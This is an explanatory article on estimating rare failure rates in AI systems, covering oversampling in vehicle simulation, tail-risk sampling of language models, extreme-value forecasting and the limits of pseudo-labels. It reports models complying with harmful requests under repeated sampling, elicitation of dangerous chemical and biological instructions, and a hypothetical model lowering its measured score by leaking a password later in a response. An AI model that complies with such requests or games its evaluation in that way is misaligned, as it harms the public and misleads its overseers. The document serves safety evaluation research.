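Engineers use designed oversampling to test vehicles and robots in simulation. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that Dietrich and colleagues published in 2026.

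1. Train a cheap model to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, and run the simulator mainly near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.
2. Draw part of the final test from the region where failures look likely and the rest from normal operation.
3. Weight the results back to normal operation and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, for example at 99.9% confidence.

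The ordinary draws in the second step protect against a bad prediction model. If they make up 20% of the test, no result can have a weight above 5, however inaccurate the model's predictions of where failures occur.

One case study simulated a car with adaptive cruise control that had to brake safely behind another car. Failures were concentrated near the edge of the conditions that a simplified model had marked as safe, and the weighted estimate converged faster than one from random testing. The method also gave tighter bounds for a drone that had to stay within a range of heights, although that system has more variables. DNV stresses that such bounds are valid only if the simulator is realistic and the engineers have described normal operation correctly. Both conditions are harder to meet for a chatbot, because a few variables can't describe a prompt the way distance and speed describe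 much of a braking problem.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, got around this by testing language models on school maths problems with blanks for the names and numbers. Their sampler fills the blanks at random at first, then gradually favours values that have appeared in failures. This works when failures are concentrated on particular values, as on one template where 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

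For one combination of model and template, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to get an equally precise estimate. For the other combinations the saving was at most about 17-fold, and where failures were spread widely there was sometimes none. The sampler also needs failures to learn from. If it finds none, it carries on sampling at random, and Kim and colleagues could report only an upper limit of 0.53 in 100,000 from a million runs. (This is higher than the rule of three gives because they used 99% confidence.)

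A model can also fail rarely on a single prompt, because its responses vary between runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied with 74% of them at least once.

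To estimate these small probabilities, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then weighted each response by how likely the original model was to write it. Weights on whole responses can shrink to almost nothing, as in the earlier 200-token example. They can limit this by having the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, because the original model's tokens don't affect the weight. Their estimates matched those from plain repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

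This method requires access to the model's weights, and it estimates the risk for one exact wording. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the probability rose from 0.02% to 45%. A developer therefore still needs a good sample of prompts, even if the estimate for each one is precise.

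*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare behaviour occurs by approaching it in steps. The researchers run a batch of prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. They used as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long responses.

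However, they use strings of randomly generated tokens as prompts, and they warn against reading the results as deployment rates. Weighting could not convert the results into deployment rates, because such strings almost never match anything a user would write. The method could be more useful with a generator of realistic prompts whose probabilities the developer knew.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

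A clean test contains more information if the developer records how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with a prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten prompts with the highest scores and plot each score against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points should often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst prompt's score in a much larger deployment. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 evaluation prompts, in which the first two rows come from the evaluation and the others from the line.

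| One prompt in | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Each evaluation prompt has at most a small chance of causing a failure, but a deployment of a million prompts is forecast to include one with about a 6.5% chance.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with automatically generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some were off by far more than that. Many of these large errors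 may not matter in practice, because the probabilities involved were tiny.

A smaller and more realistic test sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt and searched them for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. These results are encouraging, but the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source. The deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluations, while a real deployment can be a million times larger.

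Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful response rather than the chance of a specific sentence. This is closer to what a developer wants to know. Their forecasts for unseen rewordings were accurate, but they barely tested extrapolation because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

In a later test, Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Random noise tends to make this kind of forecast too high, so the errors probably came from the assumptions behind the line.

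Extrapolation works only if scores stay close to the line fitted to the evaluation data, even far beyond that data, and if the evaluation includes the kinds of prompt that will score highest in deployment. Suppose a dangerous kind makes up one prompt in 10,000. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million will include about 100. If the evaluation includes none, the line describes only the other prompts. Extrapolation therefore can't rule out an unknown dangerous kind among the 90,000 clean prompts in the oversampling example, although it could show that some known kinds are close to failing.

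Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its highest scores lie closer to the line, instead of changing the forecast. On the toxic prompts, a light version of this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 in a small model, which reduces the typical error to a little over half its former size. This is promising for known kinds of failure, but they have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The training could also lower a model's measured score without making it safer, for example if the model learns to leak a password later in its response. They checked for this in one experiment and found no such leaks.

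### Why pseudo-labels can't supply the missing failures

An imputation model learns to predict failures from labelled results. If those results contain no failures, its predictions depend on its designer's assumptions. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled results with no failures and uses the simplest imputation model, which predicts the same failure rate for every prompt. To avoid predicting zero, statisticians often add a small imaginary count of failures and successes before calculating the rate.

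| Imaginary results added | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Half a failure and half a success | 0.5 in 100,000 |
| One failure and one success | 1 in 100,000 |

The labelled data are the same in every row, and by the rule of three they are also compatible with a rate of 3 in 100,000. In a more elaborate imputation model, this choice is harder to see because it is part of the penalty or the starting assumptions, but it still determines the answer.

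Applying the model to 10 million unlabelled deployment prompts makes the average look very precise without adding any evidence about failures. Kaur notes more generally that relabelling or rescoring a test's results cannot increase the evidence they contain.

Observing a few failures helps only a little. If three of the 100,000 results are failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 in 100,000. Narrowing this interval with an imputation model requires assuming that future failures will resemble those three. The doubly robust estimator has the same problem, because its correction comes from failures in the labelled results. If there are none, it cannot correct a prediction that is too low.

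A language model used as a grader can do better, since it has learned about harmful responses from other data and can read the new ones. It can search millions of responses for candidates that people then check. But it will pass failures it doesn't recognise. If people checked 3,000 of the passed responses and found no failures, the failure rate among them could still be 100 in 100,000.

Pseudo-labels are more useful for deciding what to test. A developer can have an imputation model rank logged prompts by predicted risk, sample the highest-ranked prompts more heavily, and grade the tested model's actual responses. As long as every prompt keeps a known chance of selection, weighting corrects for the uneven sampling, so a poor ranking makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.
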